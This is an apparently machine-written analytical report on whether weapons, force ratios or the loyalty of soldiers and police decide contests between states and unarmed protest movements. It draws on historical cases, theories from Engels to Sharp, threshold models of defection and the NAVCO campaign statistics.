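# Military technology gaps and the outcomes of contests between states and unarmed populations

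## The question and the terms it needs

Governments facing a mass uprising nearly always have better weapons than the people in the street, yet some of them fall and others do not. Political scientists and sociologists have tried to work out how much of the difference comes from weapons, how much from the number of soldiers and police, and how much from whether they obey. Two recent cases had opposite outcomes. In October 2025 an elite army unit in Madagascar announced that it would not fire on protesters, and President Andry Rajoelina left the country within days (Rabary, Cocks and Paravicini 2025, *Madagascar's president has left the country after Gen Z protests, officials say*). In January 2026 Iranian security forces fired on crowds across the country and the Islamic Republic stayed in power; the government counted about 3,000 deaths and human rights organisations at least 7,000 (The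 Wall Street Journal, *The 48 Hours When Iran's Future Hung in the Balance*). In both countries the government's troops had military weapons and the protesters had nothing comparable.

### Weapons, numbers and obedience

Accounts of uprisings often fail to distinguish three quantities that can change independently. The *technology gap* is the difference in weapons, vehicles, surveillance and communications between a state's forces and its opponents. The *force ratio* is the number of security personnel relative to the population or crowd they face, usually per 1,000 inhabitants. The *loyal share* is the fraction of a state's forces that obeys orders to repress.

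A hypothetical country of 10 million people with 200,000 soldiers and police has a force ratio of 20 per 1,000. If half of those personnel ignore an order to disperse crowds, the state can use only 10 per 1,000, although it has as many weapons as before. If it then buys surveillance drones, the technology gap grows but the force ratio and the loyal share don't change.

In the Philippines in 1986, Ferdinand Marcos had a wide advantage in military technology that he could not use. Chenoweth (2017), in *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation*, describes how he sent tanks against a camp of rebel officers, with civilians massed in the way. Loyalist commanders ordered live fire, mortars and cannon. The tanks withdrew without firing, and jet pilots overhead declined to attack.

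Of the three quantities, the loyal share is the hardest to measure. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center puts it close to 100 percent for Bahrain in 2011, where virtually all military personnel carried out the regime's orders, but usually nobody has a count. AFP's *Des soldats malgaches rejoignent les milliers de manifestants à Antananarivo* noted on the day of the Malagasy mutiny that the number of soldiers who had answered the call was unknown. Even a headcount could mislead, because one army chief who refuses orders may take the whole force with him, while a thousand scattered deserters may leave the best units intact.

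Rulers plan around this. *Coup-proofing* means arranging forces so that none can overthrow the ruler, for example by creating rival units or recruiting from a favoured group. As a side effect, some units may be willing to shoot when others are not. Eyewitness evidence in the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026) indicates that the Revolutionary Guard, which is separate from Iran's regular army, and its plainclothes paramilitary force, the Basij, played the main part in the killings of 8 and 9 January.

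### Forms of defection

*Defection* means that security personnel withhold obedience, and it covers a wide range of conduct. Chenoweth distinguishes four forms:

- Shirking is disobedience that the soldier can deny: calling in sick, dragging one's feet, doing the job badly. It carries the least risk, since a commander can punish insubordination more easily than incompetence.
- Outright disobedience is open refusal without joining the opposition. In Serbia in 2000, police ignored radio orders to shoot at protesters marching on Belgrade.
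- In a partial defection, part of an institution breaks away. Army factions in Libya and Syria did this in 2011 and took their weapons with them, and civil war followed.
- Full defection is the withdrawal of a whole institution that then tries to replace the ruler, which amounts to a coup.

Other scholars classify these acts differently, so the same act can have several names. In Chenoweth's terms, an army staying in its barracks is outright disobedience. *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* (2016) classes it as "exit", along with going into exile, and reserves "resistance" for staging a coup or fighting for the challenger. In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) call it a "loyalty shift", the softer alternative to a coup.

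Croissant and colleagues also distinguish an institution's decision from desertion by individuals. In Syria, elite units attacked protesters on Bashar al-Assad's orders, and significant numbers of soldiers deserted only afterwards. In Beijing in 1989, some soldiers reportedly fraternised with demonstrators, but no intact unit changed sides. Stephan and Chenoweth's statistical study, the 2008 journal article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, is stricter and counts only large-scale, systematic breakdowns in the execution of orders. That rule is sensible for coders working from histories and encyclopedias, but it probably misses much shirking, which soldiers take care to hide.

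A defection can have causes other than the crowd's actions. Before the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, some senior officers had spent months in private talks with opposition groups about ousting him. Chenoweth interprets this as a case where the army wanted Morsi gone and used the movement to remove him.

### Who is unarmed, and what winning means

In this report, an *unarmed population* is a body of opponents without organised armed units. Some of them may throw stones or set fires. The term therefore covers protesters in Antananarivo, one of whom told AFP that her side had no weapons and used stones to protect itself from tear gas, and Iranian crowds with slingshots and Molotov cocktails. The sociologist Kurt Schock's definition of an unarmed insurrection, which Uppsala University's *Community and Consent Codebook* adopts, also allows some violence, provided the challenge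 depends primarily on nonviolent methods. A population stops being unarmed when armed units form on its side, as happened in Libya and Syria.

Most data in this field concern *maximalist campaigns*, meaning mass campaigns to remove a national leadership, expel an occupier or secede. The best-known dataset is NAVCO (Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan set out its rules in *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the opening chapter of their 2011 book. A campaign is a *success* if it fully achieves its stated goal within a year of its peak and if its actions helped bring about that result. The Greek resistance to Nazi occupation fails the second condition because the Germans left when the Allies were winning the war.

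The time limit is less settled than the rest. In their 2008 article, Stephan and Chenoweth allowed two years from the end of the campaign. A movement that peaked in 2000, ended in 2001 and got what it wanted in 2003 would count as a success under the article's rule but a failure under the book's. Under either rule, success means only that the campaign reached its own goal, and the people who marched may be disappointed by what follows. allAfrica's *Un an après, le basculement du 11 octobre 2025 divise encore* (2026) reports that in Madagascar the colonel who led the mutiny was sworn in as president within a week.

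A state can clear the streets by force and still lose the contest. Croissant and colleagues studied the "dictator's endgame," in which a mostly peaceful movement demands that an autocrat leave office, the police cannot contain it, and the ruler turns to the army. They found forty such episodes between 1946 and 2014. The army first responded with large-scale violence in nineteen of them, and in twelve of those the leader lost power within a year. Polish troops and police bloodily suppressed the shipyard workers in 1970, and Władysław Gomułka's own Politburo then removed him. In Thailand in 1973, soldiers used lethal force on the crowds, the king intervened, and the prime minister resigned and left the country.

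The figure of twelve out of nineteen is based on each army's initial reaction. Venezuela in 1958 is one of the twelve, even though the crackdown there gave way to mutinies. The figure is therefore evidence that an army's initial obedience often fails to save a ruler, but much weaker evidence about obedience that lasts.

One reason a cleared street may not stay clear is *backfire*, meaning repression that increases participation in a campaign or defection from the state. In November 1991 Indonesian troops killed more than two hundred nonviolent protesters in Dili, in occupied East Timor. A British cameraman's footage of the killings caused outrage abroad, and the East Timorese intensified their protests and carried them into Indonesia itself. Independence came more than ten years later, after an economic crisis, a change of president in Jakarta and the arrival of an international military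 force, which shows how hard it is to credit an outcome to any single cause.

### A gap that hardly varies

The main difficulty in judging what weapons contribute to contests with unarmed populations is that the technology gap is nearly always huge. In all forty endgames, an army faced a mostly peaceful crowd. By a count of the outcomes in the table, the leader left within a year in thirty-one cases and stayed in nine. A gap that is roughly the same in every case cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

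The army's response varied much more. The leader was gone within a year in 19 of the 21 cases where the army shifted its loyalty or staged a coup, compared with 12 of the 19 where it began with repression. The difference is in the direction one would expect if obedience matters, but forty cases are few and armies do not choose their responses at random.

A factor can strongly affect outcomes even when it is constant across all the observed cases, and there are two plausible ways weapons might do so here.

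One is that better weapons reduce the number of loyal soldiers a state needs. Let *N* be the total number of security personnel, *s* the loyal share, and *n* the number of obedient personnel it takes to hold the country. The state holds if

*s* × *N* ≥ *n*, or equivalently *s* ≥ *n* / *N*.

If the invented country's regime needs 50,000 of its 200,000 personnel to keep control with rifles and trucks, it needs a loyal share of 25 percent. If machine guns, armoured vehicles and monitored telephones allow 10,000 to do the same work, it needs only 5 percent. The better equipment would change the outcome only if the true loyal share lay between 5 and 25 percent, since a regime with less would fall either way and one with more would survive either way. In a comparison of uprisings, loyalty could therefore appear to matter everywhere and weapons almost nowhere, even though the weapons determined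 how much loyalty each regime needed.

The other possibility is deterrence. People who expect machine guns may stay at home, and a dataset of uprisings will not include one that never started. Chenoweth and Stephan acknowledge in *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns* that they cannot measure these "nonstarters", and that campaigns a state crushed early are also likely to be missing. They proceed because, they argue, the omission affects violent campaigns as much as nonviolent ones, and because they are comparing how well campaigns perform, regardless of why they began.

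Those are reasonable answers to the two authors' question of whether nonviolent methods outperform violent ones. They help much less with the question about weapons. If the technology gap matters mainly because it keeps people indoors, or lets police break up the first small march, then its effect lies almost entirely in the missing cases. The forty endgames have the same limitation, more severely, because the list includes an episode only if the police have already failed. For scale, Croissant and colleagues cite a finding that only 7 percent of the autocratic leaders who lost power between 1950 and 2012 fell to nonviolent mass protest, while a third fell to coups by soldiers or other insiders.

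### What each position predicts

Three positions are worth keeping apart, and they disagree about less than one might suppose.

| Situation | Weapons decide | Obedience decides | Weapons decide only if soldiers obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap, most soldiers obey | State survives | State survives | State survives |
| Wide gap, most soldiers refuse | State survives if a few loyal units keep the heavy weapons | State falls | State falls |
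| Narrow gap, most soldiers obey | State may fall | State survives | State may fall |

A case like Bahrain in 2011, where the technology gap was wide and nearly all soldiers obeyed orders, cannot help us choose between the three positions, because all of them predict that the regime survives. Cases where soldiers in a well-armed state refuse orders en masse distinguish the first position from the other two. Distinguishing the second from the third requires cases where obedient soldiers face opponents who are nearly as well equipped. That evidence has to come from armed rebellions, since unarmed crowds are never so well equipped.

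Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham (2014) make the strongest claim for the importance of military obedience in *Staying Quartered*, where they write that presidents have "invariably" fallen when militaries refused to put down an uprising. They based this on seven refusals between 2000 and 2011. The longer list in Croissant and colleagues contains two exceptions, Albania in 1990 and Madagascar in 1991, where the army shifted its loyalty and the leader was still in office a year later. Both are mild exceptions, since the leaders made concessions and were out of office within about two years, after the opposition won elections. South Africa is a harder case for the view that soldiers decide every outcome. Chenoweth points out that its security forces kept repressing the black townships until the end of apartheid, yet boycotts, sanctions and divestment still brought the government to the negotiating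 table.

Defection may also be partly a result of a collapse already under way, because officers who think a president is about to fall have good reason to refuse his orders. Even a strong correlation between defection and the fall of rulers would look much the same whether defection caused the fall or resulted from it.

The fewer loyal soldiers a state needs, the harder it is to tell the third position from the first. Remotely operated weapons, such as drones whose human operators decide when to fire, might greatly reduce that number, but each operator can still refuse. An autonomous weapon, which once activated selects and attacks targets without further human decision, could do a soldier's work without a soldier who could refuse. If a state had enough of these weapons, the share of its soldiers who stayed loyal might no longer constrain it at all. All the uprisings in the datasets were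 against states that still had this constraint.

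## Theories: does power rest on weapons or on obedience?

### The case for weapons

The argument that weapons decide whether an uprising succeeds was already being made in the nineteenth century. In *Introduction to Karl Marx's The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850* (1895), Friedrich Engels explained why the kind of uprising that had shaken Europe's capitals in 1848 would no longer succeed. Engels was Marx's closest collaborator and had fought in the German risings of 1849, so his socialist readers could hardly attribute his conclusion to hostility toward their cause.

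Most of Engels's reasons were technical. Soldiers carried smooth-bore, muzzle-loading muskets in 1848, but by 1895 they had magazine rifles that, by his figures, shot four times as far, ten times as accurately and ten times as fast. A single percussion shell could now demolish the best barricade, and army engineers had dynamite instead of pickaxes for breaking through walls. The new quarters of the big cities had long, straight, broad streets that suited rifles and cannon, and Engels thought a revolutionary would have to be mad to choose Berlin's new working-class districts for a barricade fight.

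The force ratio had also shifted in the army's favor. Paris and Berlin had grown less than fourfold since 1848, and their garrisons had grown by more than that. Railways could more than double a garrison in 24 hours, so insurgents who outnumbered the local troops one day might not the next. Up to 1848 insurgents could make their own ammunition from powder and lead, but by 1895 each type of gun needed its own factory-made cartridge.

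George Orwell generalised much the same point in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945). He proposed that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. In his view, tanks, battleships and bombers favour the state, while muskets, rifles and hand grenades give "claws to the weak". Almost any country could produce a flintlock musket, and Orwell credited this with the success of the American and French revolutions. The breech-loading rifle was more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle. He thought every later advance had helped the state against the individual, and that an atomic bomb only three or four countries could build might deprive the exploited of all power to revolt.

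Orwell offered the rule in a short magazine article without testing it, and he expected exceptions. The rule is useful here because it covers three centuries, during which the technology gap narrowed and then widened again. But it concerns whether rebels can get the dominant weapon, so it doesn't apply to a crowd that never tries to arm itself.

### How many soldiers a war requires

Weapons can also matter without anyone firing them at a crowd. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski described what he called the military participation ratio, the share of a population that the state uses in its armed forces. When a state needs a large share of its adult men to win a war, they can ask for something in return for their cooperation. They have much less bargaining power if a small professional force is enough. Andreski treated the ease of suppression as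 a separate influence, since weapons that let a few people hold down many reduce what the many can demand, regardless of what the army needs abroad.

Andreski was gloomy about the "increasing preponderance of organized armed forces over the unarmed population", in a passage that Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) reproduces. He thought that this, together with better transport and communications, would make it fairly easy for one power to keep down the population of the whole world.

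Later scholars developed the bargaining half of the idea. Yagil Levy (2012), in *Rewarding Sacrifice*, describes a "republican exchange" in which citizens risk their lives as soldiers and pay taxes, and the state gives them protection and rights. Levy cites Andreski's point that rights and welfare helped to secure the loyalty of the masses once mass armies had armed them. He limits the argument to democracies and to authoritarian regimes with republican principles. In many other autocracies, he observes, soldiers get direct advantages for themselves and no wider social contract follows. This makes the argument harder to apply here, because most unarmed uprisings against a national leadership take place in autocracies.

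Tony Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested whether conscription wins people the vote. They compared two explanations. The first is that men who must fight demand the vote as compensation. The second is that conscription creates a threat of revolt by gathering and arming large numbers of men. If compensation matters, conscription should extend the male franchise, especially during wars. If the threat of revolt matters, conscription should also bring wider democratic reforms, especially just after wars, when the troops come home and no longer have a foreign enemy to fight.

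Their data begin in the early nineteenth century. After dropping countries and years in which all men could already vote, they had 1,371 country-years and 47 extensions of the vote to new social classes. Conscription made countries more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime. It had no discernible effect on women's suffrage, which fits the exchange of military service for the vote, since very few countries in the sample conscripted women. The researchers also found no link between conscription and democratisation beyond the vote.

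The evidence favours the view that ordinary men gained influence because the state needed them over the view that they gained it because the state feared armed men. But the evidence is limited, because the whole wartime effect depends on those of the 47 extensions that fell in war years.

Railways helped garrisons, as Engels noted, but they also let states move and feed armies of millions, which made those states dependent on far more of their citizens. Weapons that deliver explosives from a distance later reduced the need for such armies. The *Online Appendix for Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* describes data on great powers from 1600 to 2000 that include only troops intended for use against foreign adversaries. These data can help trace how many soldiers wars required, but not how many a government needs to hold its own capital. Replacing more soldiers with machines would lower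 both numbers.

### Engels on the soldiers' morale

Engels thought that the outcome of street fighting had always depended on more than weapons. He believed that insurgents had very rarely defeated an army in the street as one army defeats another, and that they had seldom counted on doing so. They hoped instead to make the troops waver. Even in the heyday of street fighting, he wrote, the barricade produced "more of a moral than a material effect".

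He went through the cases. In Paris in July 1830 and again in February 1848, a civic guard of armed citizens stood between the insurgents and the army. It either joined the rising or hesitated so visibly that the regular troops hesitated too. It also handed over weapons. In June 1848 the civic guard opposed the rising from the start, and the rising failed. In Berlin in March 1848 the troops were exhausted and badly fed, and their command was paralysed. The risings in Vienna in October 1848 and Dresden in May 1849 failed because the commanders followed purely military criteria and their soldiers remained reliable.

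These cases are a problem for Orwell's argument. In 1848 the army's standard weapon was still the muzzle-loading gun, and insurgents could make their own ammunition, yet they lost wherever the troops held firm. Cheap weapons may have given ordinary people a chance, but on Engels's evidence it was a poor one unless soldiers gave way.

Technology and morale are also linked in Engels's account, although he does not explain how. The defenders of a barricade won if it stood long enough for the soldiers to lose their resolve. Artillery that destroys the barricade with one shell gives soldiers less time to look at the people behind it, talk to them or begin to doubt their orders. Better weapons might therefore keep soldiers obedient by shortening the encounter. Engels also wrote that by 1849 soldiers no longer saw "the people" behind the barricade but rebels and plunderers, because the middle classes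 had gone over to the governments.

The German printings of 1895 left out the sentence in which Engels called the troops' steadfastness the main point to keep in view for future street fighting as well. Without it, the dependence on morale seems more like a feature of past fighting. Engels also had a political reason to stress how hopeless the barricade had become, since he wanted socialists to keep winning elections and not give the army an excuse for a massacre. Yet he thought weapons had limits, and wrote that all the magazine rifles of Europe and America were not enough to shoot a party of millions out of existence.

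### The case for obedience

Around 1550, Étienne de La Boétie, a young Frenchman who later became a judge, asked in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* why so many people submit to one ruler. Two men, or possibly ten, may fear one, he wrote, but cowardice cannot explain why a million fail to protect themselves against him. He attributed their submission largely to habit. He argued that a tyrant has only the power that people lend him, so they can end his rule without attacking him if they stop serving. La Boétie did not publish the essay in his lifetime, though copies circulated privately.

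The American political scientist Gene Sharp based his theory of nonviolent struggle, set out in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), on the premise that power depends on obedience. He listed six sources of a ruler's power: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and sanctions (the ability to punish). A ruler depends on other people for all six. For example, tax officials collect the money, engineers keep the electricity on, and clerks know where the files are.

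Sharp gave two answers to the obvious objection to La Boétie, that people obey when the alternative is prison or a bullet. First, punishment gives people a reason to obey but does not physically make them do so, and people sometimes accept the punishment. Second, rulers depend on police and soldiers to carry it out. If they stop, the ruler can no longer punish anyone, however many rifles are in the armoury. On this argument, a ruler loses power if enough people refuse to cooperate for long enough despite repression.

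The argument is hard to fault logically, but it doesn't explain how enough people come to stop obeying at the same time. Each person decides alone or with a few friends, and anyone who stops obeying while everyone else continues goes to prison. A population could therefore obey a ruler for decades even if everyone wanted him gone. La Boétie's puzzle is then mainly a coordination problem, and habit explains less of it than he thought.

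### Whose consent a ruler needs

Critics have also asked who "the people" are in this theory. Brian Martin, in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), objected that dividing society into a ruler and his subjects leaves out structures such as class and bureaucracy, which give some groups a stake in the system and other groups little power to disrupt it. A ruler may therefore need the consent of only a minority. Suppose a regime can control a country of 10 million with 50,000 obedient soldiers and police, half a percent of the population. If it pays them from oil revenue and recruits them from one favoured region, most of the remaining population could withdraw their consent and it might have little effect. Withdrawing consent is even less effective against a government that wants to drive a group out, because a strike by people whose labour it does not want puts little pressure on it.

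The usual reply is that the minority depends on others. Soldiers need food, fuel, wages and housing for their families. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung wrote of a "great chain of nonviolence", in which people with no direct hold over a ruler influence others closer to him, who influence others in turn. La Boétie described an early version of this chain in the last part of the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. A tyrant, he wrote, has five or six confidants, who have six hundred people profiting under them, who in turn maintain six thousand, and so on. He meant this to explain why tyranny is stable, but obedience can also fail at each layer. Similarly, the boycotts in South Africa had some force because the white minority's economy needed black workers and customers.

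Sharp's theory survives with this reply, but in a weaker form. It now places power over the ruler with whoever he depends on, rather than with the population. Anyone can identify those people after he has fallen. For the theory to be useful in advance, an analyst using it has to list the groups whose refusal would matter before they refuse. For a contest in the streets, soldiers and police belong near the top of the list.

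### What soldiers can do with their position

*Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943), by the English writer Katharine Chorley, was an early attempt to compare what armies had done in many revolutions. According to *Armies and Revolutions* (1944), a review in The Spectator, the book's main thesis is that the political position of the armed forces, and what they do as a result, generally decides whether a revolutionary movement succeeds. Chorley held that insurgents could not defeat a professional army using its technical resources at full strength, so something such as a lost war had to cripple the army first. Like Engels, she thought that weapons decide the contest if soldiers obey, and that insurgents win when soldiers don't.

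The reviewer noted that Chorley had worked from secondary sources, but thought she had chosen them well. A bigger weakness is that her histories, like the campaign datasets, rarely include movements that police broke up early. Her thesis has nevertheless lasted. The sociologist Jeff Goodwin (2015), in *Armies and the Art of Revolution Revisited*, called the book a neglected classic, and Zoltan Barany (2013), in *Armies and Revolutions*, treated it as known that a revolution's success largely depends on how the regular army responds.

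Chorley ended by asking how a society could have an army that would not turn against it. The reviewer replied that armed forces must be efficient as well as safe. Milan Svolik's *Contracting on Violence* (2013) uses game theory to analyse a dictator's version of this problem. It is a case of moral hazard, which economists say arises when someone hires an agent and cannot fully control what the agent does with the job. Only the military can defeat mass, organised and potentially violent opposition for the dictator, but it could also use its guns to remove him. The generals can use that position to demand money, autonomy and a say in policy.

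Svolik concluded that armies should be most likely to intervene when the mass threat to a ruler is intermediate rather than severe, and found support for this in his data on military interventions in many countries. His reasoning is roughly that a ruler under little threat can manage without the army and keep it weak, while a ruler under severe threat needs the army so much that he gives the generals what they want, which leaves them no reason to move against him. At intermediate levels, each side is tempted to test how far it can push the other, and sometimes misjudges. The absence of a coup therefore doesn't prove that an army is obedient, because the generals may already have what they want.

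The same problem arises before any crowd has gathered. Dragu and Przeworski's *Preventive Repression* models the specialised security agencies that stop opponents from organising. Agents in these agencies can also use their positions to gain political influence at the ruler's expense. Informers, censors and secret police who followed orders may have done as much as weapons to prevent some uprisings.

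### How much loyalty a state needs

Some arithmetic shows how weapons and obedience combine. The numbers are invented. Suppose a state needs a capacity *C* to keep control, where one unit is the amount of control that a soldier with a rifle supplies. It has *N* soldiers, each supplying *k* units with the equipment at hand, and a share *d* of them defects. The state holds if

*N* × *k* × (1 − *d*) ≥ *C*.

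This is the earlier condition on the loyal share with the equipment made explicit, since the number of obedient soldiers the state needs is now *C* / *k*. The largest share of defectors it can survive is

*d* = 1 − *C* / (*N* × *k*).

Let *N* be 50,000 and *C* be 20,000.

| Capacity per soldier (*k*) | Capacity if all obey | Loyal soldiers needed | Largest defection the state survives |
|---|---|---|---|
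| 1 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 60% |
| 4 | 200,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 98% |

Better weapons lower the required loyal share, but no finite value of *k* brings it to zero. That may not help the crowd much, because a ruler who struggles to find 20,000 men who will shoot at their compatriots may still find 1,000. That is the size of a palace guard, which many rulers already keep as part of their coup-proofing. But Svolik's problem gets worse when the ruler depends on so few soldiers. If he has exactly the 1,000 loyal soldiers he needs, they all know that losing fifty of them would bring him down.

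The formula treats *C* as fixed, but *C* grows with the size of the crowd and the number of cities in which people come out. If *C* rises fivefold to 100,000, the state with *k* = 1 falls without a single defection, because its whole army supplies only 50,000. The state with *k* = 4 can now survive the defection of only half its troops, while the state with *k* = 20 can still survive the defection of 90 percent. Large crowds can therefore defeat badly equipped states even when soldiers obey, but are much less effective against very well-equipped ones.

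A single *k* is also a simplification, because equipment that helps with one task may be useless for another. A machine gun multiplies one man's ability to clear a square but does little to help him find a strike committee or get dockers back to work. If using it causes backfire, *C* and *d* may both rise.

Then there is the question of what defectors do next. The formula assumes they go home. Suppose instead that all of them fight for the other side with the weapons they were issued, and that each defector cancels out one loyal soldier. The condition becomes

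*N* × *k* × (1 − 2*d*) ≥ *C*,

and the limits in the table fall by half, to 30, 45 and 49 percent. However good the weapons are, the state can no longer survive the defection of half its army, since the defectors have the same weapons. Real fighting is messier than this subtraction, and a careful ruler gives the best equipment to the units he trusts. But the calculation suggests that a high *k* protects a state best against soldiers who merely stay in barracks. It protects much less against soldiers who change sides and take their tanks with them. It also matters who controls the weapons after a split, which is a question that a count of defectors cannot answer.

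### How refusals spread

So far *d* has been a number supplied from outside. In practice, one soldier's refusal affects the next soldier's decision, because refusing is dangerous alone but fairly safe in a crowd. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analyzed this kind of dependence in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using the example of a riot, but his analysis also applies to a mutiny.

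A hypothetical company of 100 soldiers has orders to fire. Each soldier has a threshold, the number of others he must see refuse before he refuses too. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one soldier at each. The soldier with threshold 0 refuses first. The soldier with threshold 1 has now seen one refusal, so he refuses too. That makes two, which is enough for the soldier with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have refused.

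If the soldier whose threshold was 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first soldier would still lower his rifle, but the mutiny would end there because nobody else would have a threshold of 1 or less. The average threshold in the company would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. An observer who interviewed every soldier the night before would find this company practically identical to the original, but the day after he would probably describe the original as deeply disaffected and this one as loyal apart from one troublemaker.

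This result changes how to read the table above, because better weapons affect the outcome only when a cascade of refusals stops partway. Suppose each of the 100 soldiers represents one of 100 equal units in the army of 50,000, *C* is again 20,000, and defectors stay out of the fighting. Whether *k* is 1, 4 or 20, the state falls if all the units refuse and survives if only one does. If the gap in thresholds is higher up, with the unit at 70 moved to 71, refusals spread to 70 units and stop. A state with *k* = 1 then falls, because it can survive only 60 percent defection, while a state with *k* = 4 survives.

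The protection a ruler gets from better equipment thus depends on how far defection usually spreads. If the share of the army that defects were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, states with *k* of 1, 4 and 20 would survive 60, 90 and 98 percent of the time. If defection were equally likely to stop after one unit or spread to the whole army, all three would survive half the time. Real armies presumably lie between these extremes. Elite units that are better paid or from a different ethnic group may have such high thresholds for defecting that a cascade among conscripts never reaches them.

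The example leaves out several things about real armies. It assumes that every soldier can see how many others have refused, but officers can keep units apart, take away telephones and bring in troops from distant provinces. Thresholds can also change. An officer who shoots the first man to lower his rifle raises the threshold of everyone watching, and a crowd that offers the soldiers food may lower their thresholds. One general can also decide for thousands of men at once. These factors affect where a cascade stops, but a tiny difference in who is standing next to whom may still decide between a full mutiny and none.

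### Hidden preferences and prediction

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), on the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989, the economist Timur Kuran explained why nobody knows all the thresholds needed to calculate the outcome. Many people living under a repressive government hide what they want and pretend to support it, which Kuran called preference falsification. Each person would stop pretending once public opposition reached a certain level, but they have good reason to keep that level to themselves and may not know it until it is reached.

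Soldiers have more reason than most civilians to hide disloyalty, since disloyal talk can get them court-martialed. A ruler who plants informers in the barracks may discourage plots, but he also teaches everyone to sound loyal, which makes his reports on morale less reliable. He knows *N* and *k* from his inventories but has to guess *d*. This uncertainty may be one reason some rulers hesitate to order troops to fire, since the order would also publicly test whether the army obeys.

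Kuran concluded that revolutions will continue to surprise people, including those who lead them, yet look inevitable afterwards. Once a regime falls, the incentive to feign support for it reverses. People who kept quiet voice their grievances, and some who were content claim they had always been opposed. An officer who changed sides on the last day has good reason to say he had doubted the regime for years. Histories of defection rely heavily on such testimony, so they may overstate how disaffected armies were before the fall.

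Barany is more hopeful about prediction. He argues that an analyst who knows enough about the army, the state, the society and the foreign pressures can make a highly educated guess about how the generals will respond. He and Kuran disagree less than it seems, because a few generals with known careers, rivalries and business interests are easier to study than 50,000 conscripts. But generals also have to guess whether their own men would obey, so the hidden thresholds still matter. To settle how much can be known, analysts would have to write down probabilities before uprisings are decided and score them afterwards. Explanations produced after the ruler has gone are much weaker evidence because, if Kuran is right, almost any fallen regime will seem in hindsight to have been doomed.

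## Statistics on unarmed campaigns since 1900

If Kuran is right, nobody can measure what share of a state's forces is loyal until those forces are ordered to act. Researchers can still take the cruder approach of listing every large campaign they find, recording who won and whether the state's forces broke ranks, and looking for patterns. Most of the numbers quoted about unarmed uprisings come from one such list, NAVCO, and its successors.

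### How the datasets are built

The first version of the dataset has one row for each of 323 campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth define a campaign as a series of observable, continuous tactics in pursuit of a political objective. It can last days or years and, unlike a riot, has discernible leaders and often a name. Each row describes the campaign's peak year, which is the one with the most participants or, if nobody recorded participation, the year the campaign ended.

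The two researchers selected violent and nonviolent campaigns differently. For the nonviolent ones, they searched the literature on civil resistance and social movements, checked the results against encyclopedias and case studies, and asked experts what was missing. They took the violent ones mostly from an updated list of civil wars by the Correlates of War project, which requires 1,000 battle deaths. The list therefore omits an armed group that the police destroyed after fifty deaths, as well as a protest movement that nobody wrote about. Both methods favour campaigns that made some progress, though not necessarily to the same degree.

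A campaign counts as nonviolent if it relied primarily or entirely on nonviolent methods, and as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence. This simplifies groups like the African National Congress, which used both. According to Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), about 40 percent of nonviolent campaigns also had a violent flank. The nonviolent category is therefore close to "unarmed", if unarmed campaigns can include some stone-throwing.

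Each campaign's outcome is coded as a success, a limited success or a failure. In a limited success, the campaign wins significant concessions but not its goal, such as autonomy instead of independence. The 2008 article counted campaigns still running in 2006 as failures, which lowers the success rate of armed rebellions more than that of unarmed campaigns because armed rebellions tend to last longer.

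Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists later versions of the dataset. Version 1.3 covers campaigns from 1900 to 2019, and version 2.1 has a separate row for each year of a campaign between 1945 and 2013. Researchers can use the yearly rows to check whether an army defected before or after something else changed.

### Success rates

| Campaigns | Nonviolent successes | Violent successes |
|---|---|---|
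| 1900–2006 (Stephan and Chenoweth) | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019, completed campaigns only (Chenoweth) | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 (Chenoweth) | under 34% | 8% |

The 2020 figures draw on 325 nonviolent and 303 violent campaigns, 565 of which had finished by the end of 2019. A further 16 percent of the nonviolent campaigns and 12 percent of the violent ones ended in limited success. The violent success rate is the same as in 2008, even though Chenoweth excluded unfinished campaigns, which were counted as failures in the earlier figures. That earlier method therefore probably did not create the gap between nonviolent and violent success rates.

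Since 1900, armed rebellions have succeeded about half as often as unarmed campaigns, even though their weapons narrowed the technology gap with the state at least slightly. This suggests that weapons alone do not decide these contests. But the two groups may not have faced the same kinds of opponents. People may choose unarmed protest where they think the army is reluctant to shoot, and armed rebellion where they know it is willing. If so, the high success rate of unarmed campaigns is partly due to the disloyalty of the armies they faced.

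Chenoweth argues that most regimes meet unarmed protesters with brute force, and rejects the idea that nonviolent campaigns win mainly against regimes that are weak or unwilling to use mass violence. The 2008 data support the claim about brute force. Of the 267 campaigns in the regressions, 234 faced a violent crackdown. Among those, the ratio of success to failure was about six times higher for nonviolent campaigns than for violent ones, after adjustment for several other factors. The crackdown measure is weak because it records only whether a violent crackdown occurred, so police beating marchers and an army shelling a town get the same score.

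In the same article, Stephan and Chenoweth found that state violence had no significant effect on a nonviolent campaign's chances of success, although they had predicted that it would improve them. Repression has plainly backfired in some cases, as in East Timor, but the article offers little support for backfire as a general rule.

### Defection and the odds of winning

In a regression on 94 nonviolent campaigns, large-scale defection by the security forces multiplied the odds of success rather than failure by about 46. In a separate regression on 173 violent campaigns, it roughly doubled those odds, but that estimate was not statistically significant.

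Stephan and Chenoweth describe the first result as making success forty-six times more likely, which can mislead because the 46 multiplies the odds (the ratio of successes to failures), not the probability. Leaving limited successes aside, a campaign with a 20 percent chance has odds of one to four, and multiplying those odds by 46 raises its chance to about 92 percent. An even chance would rise to about 98 percent.

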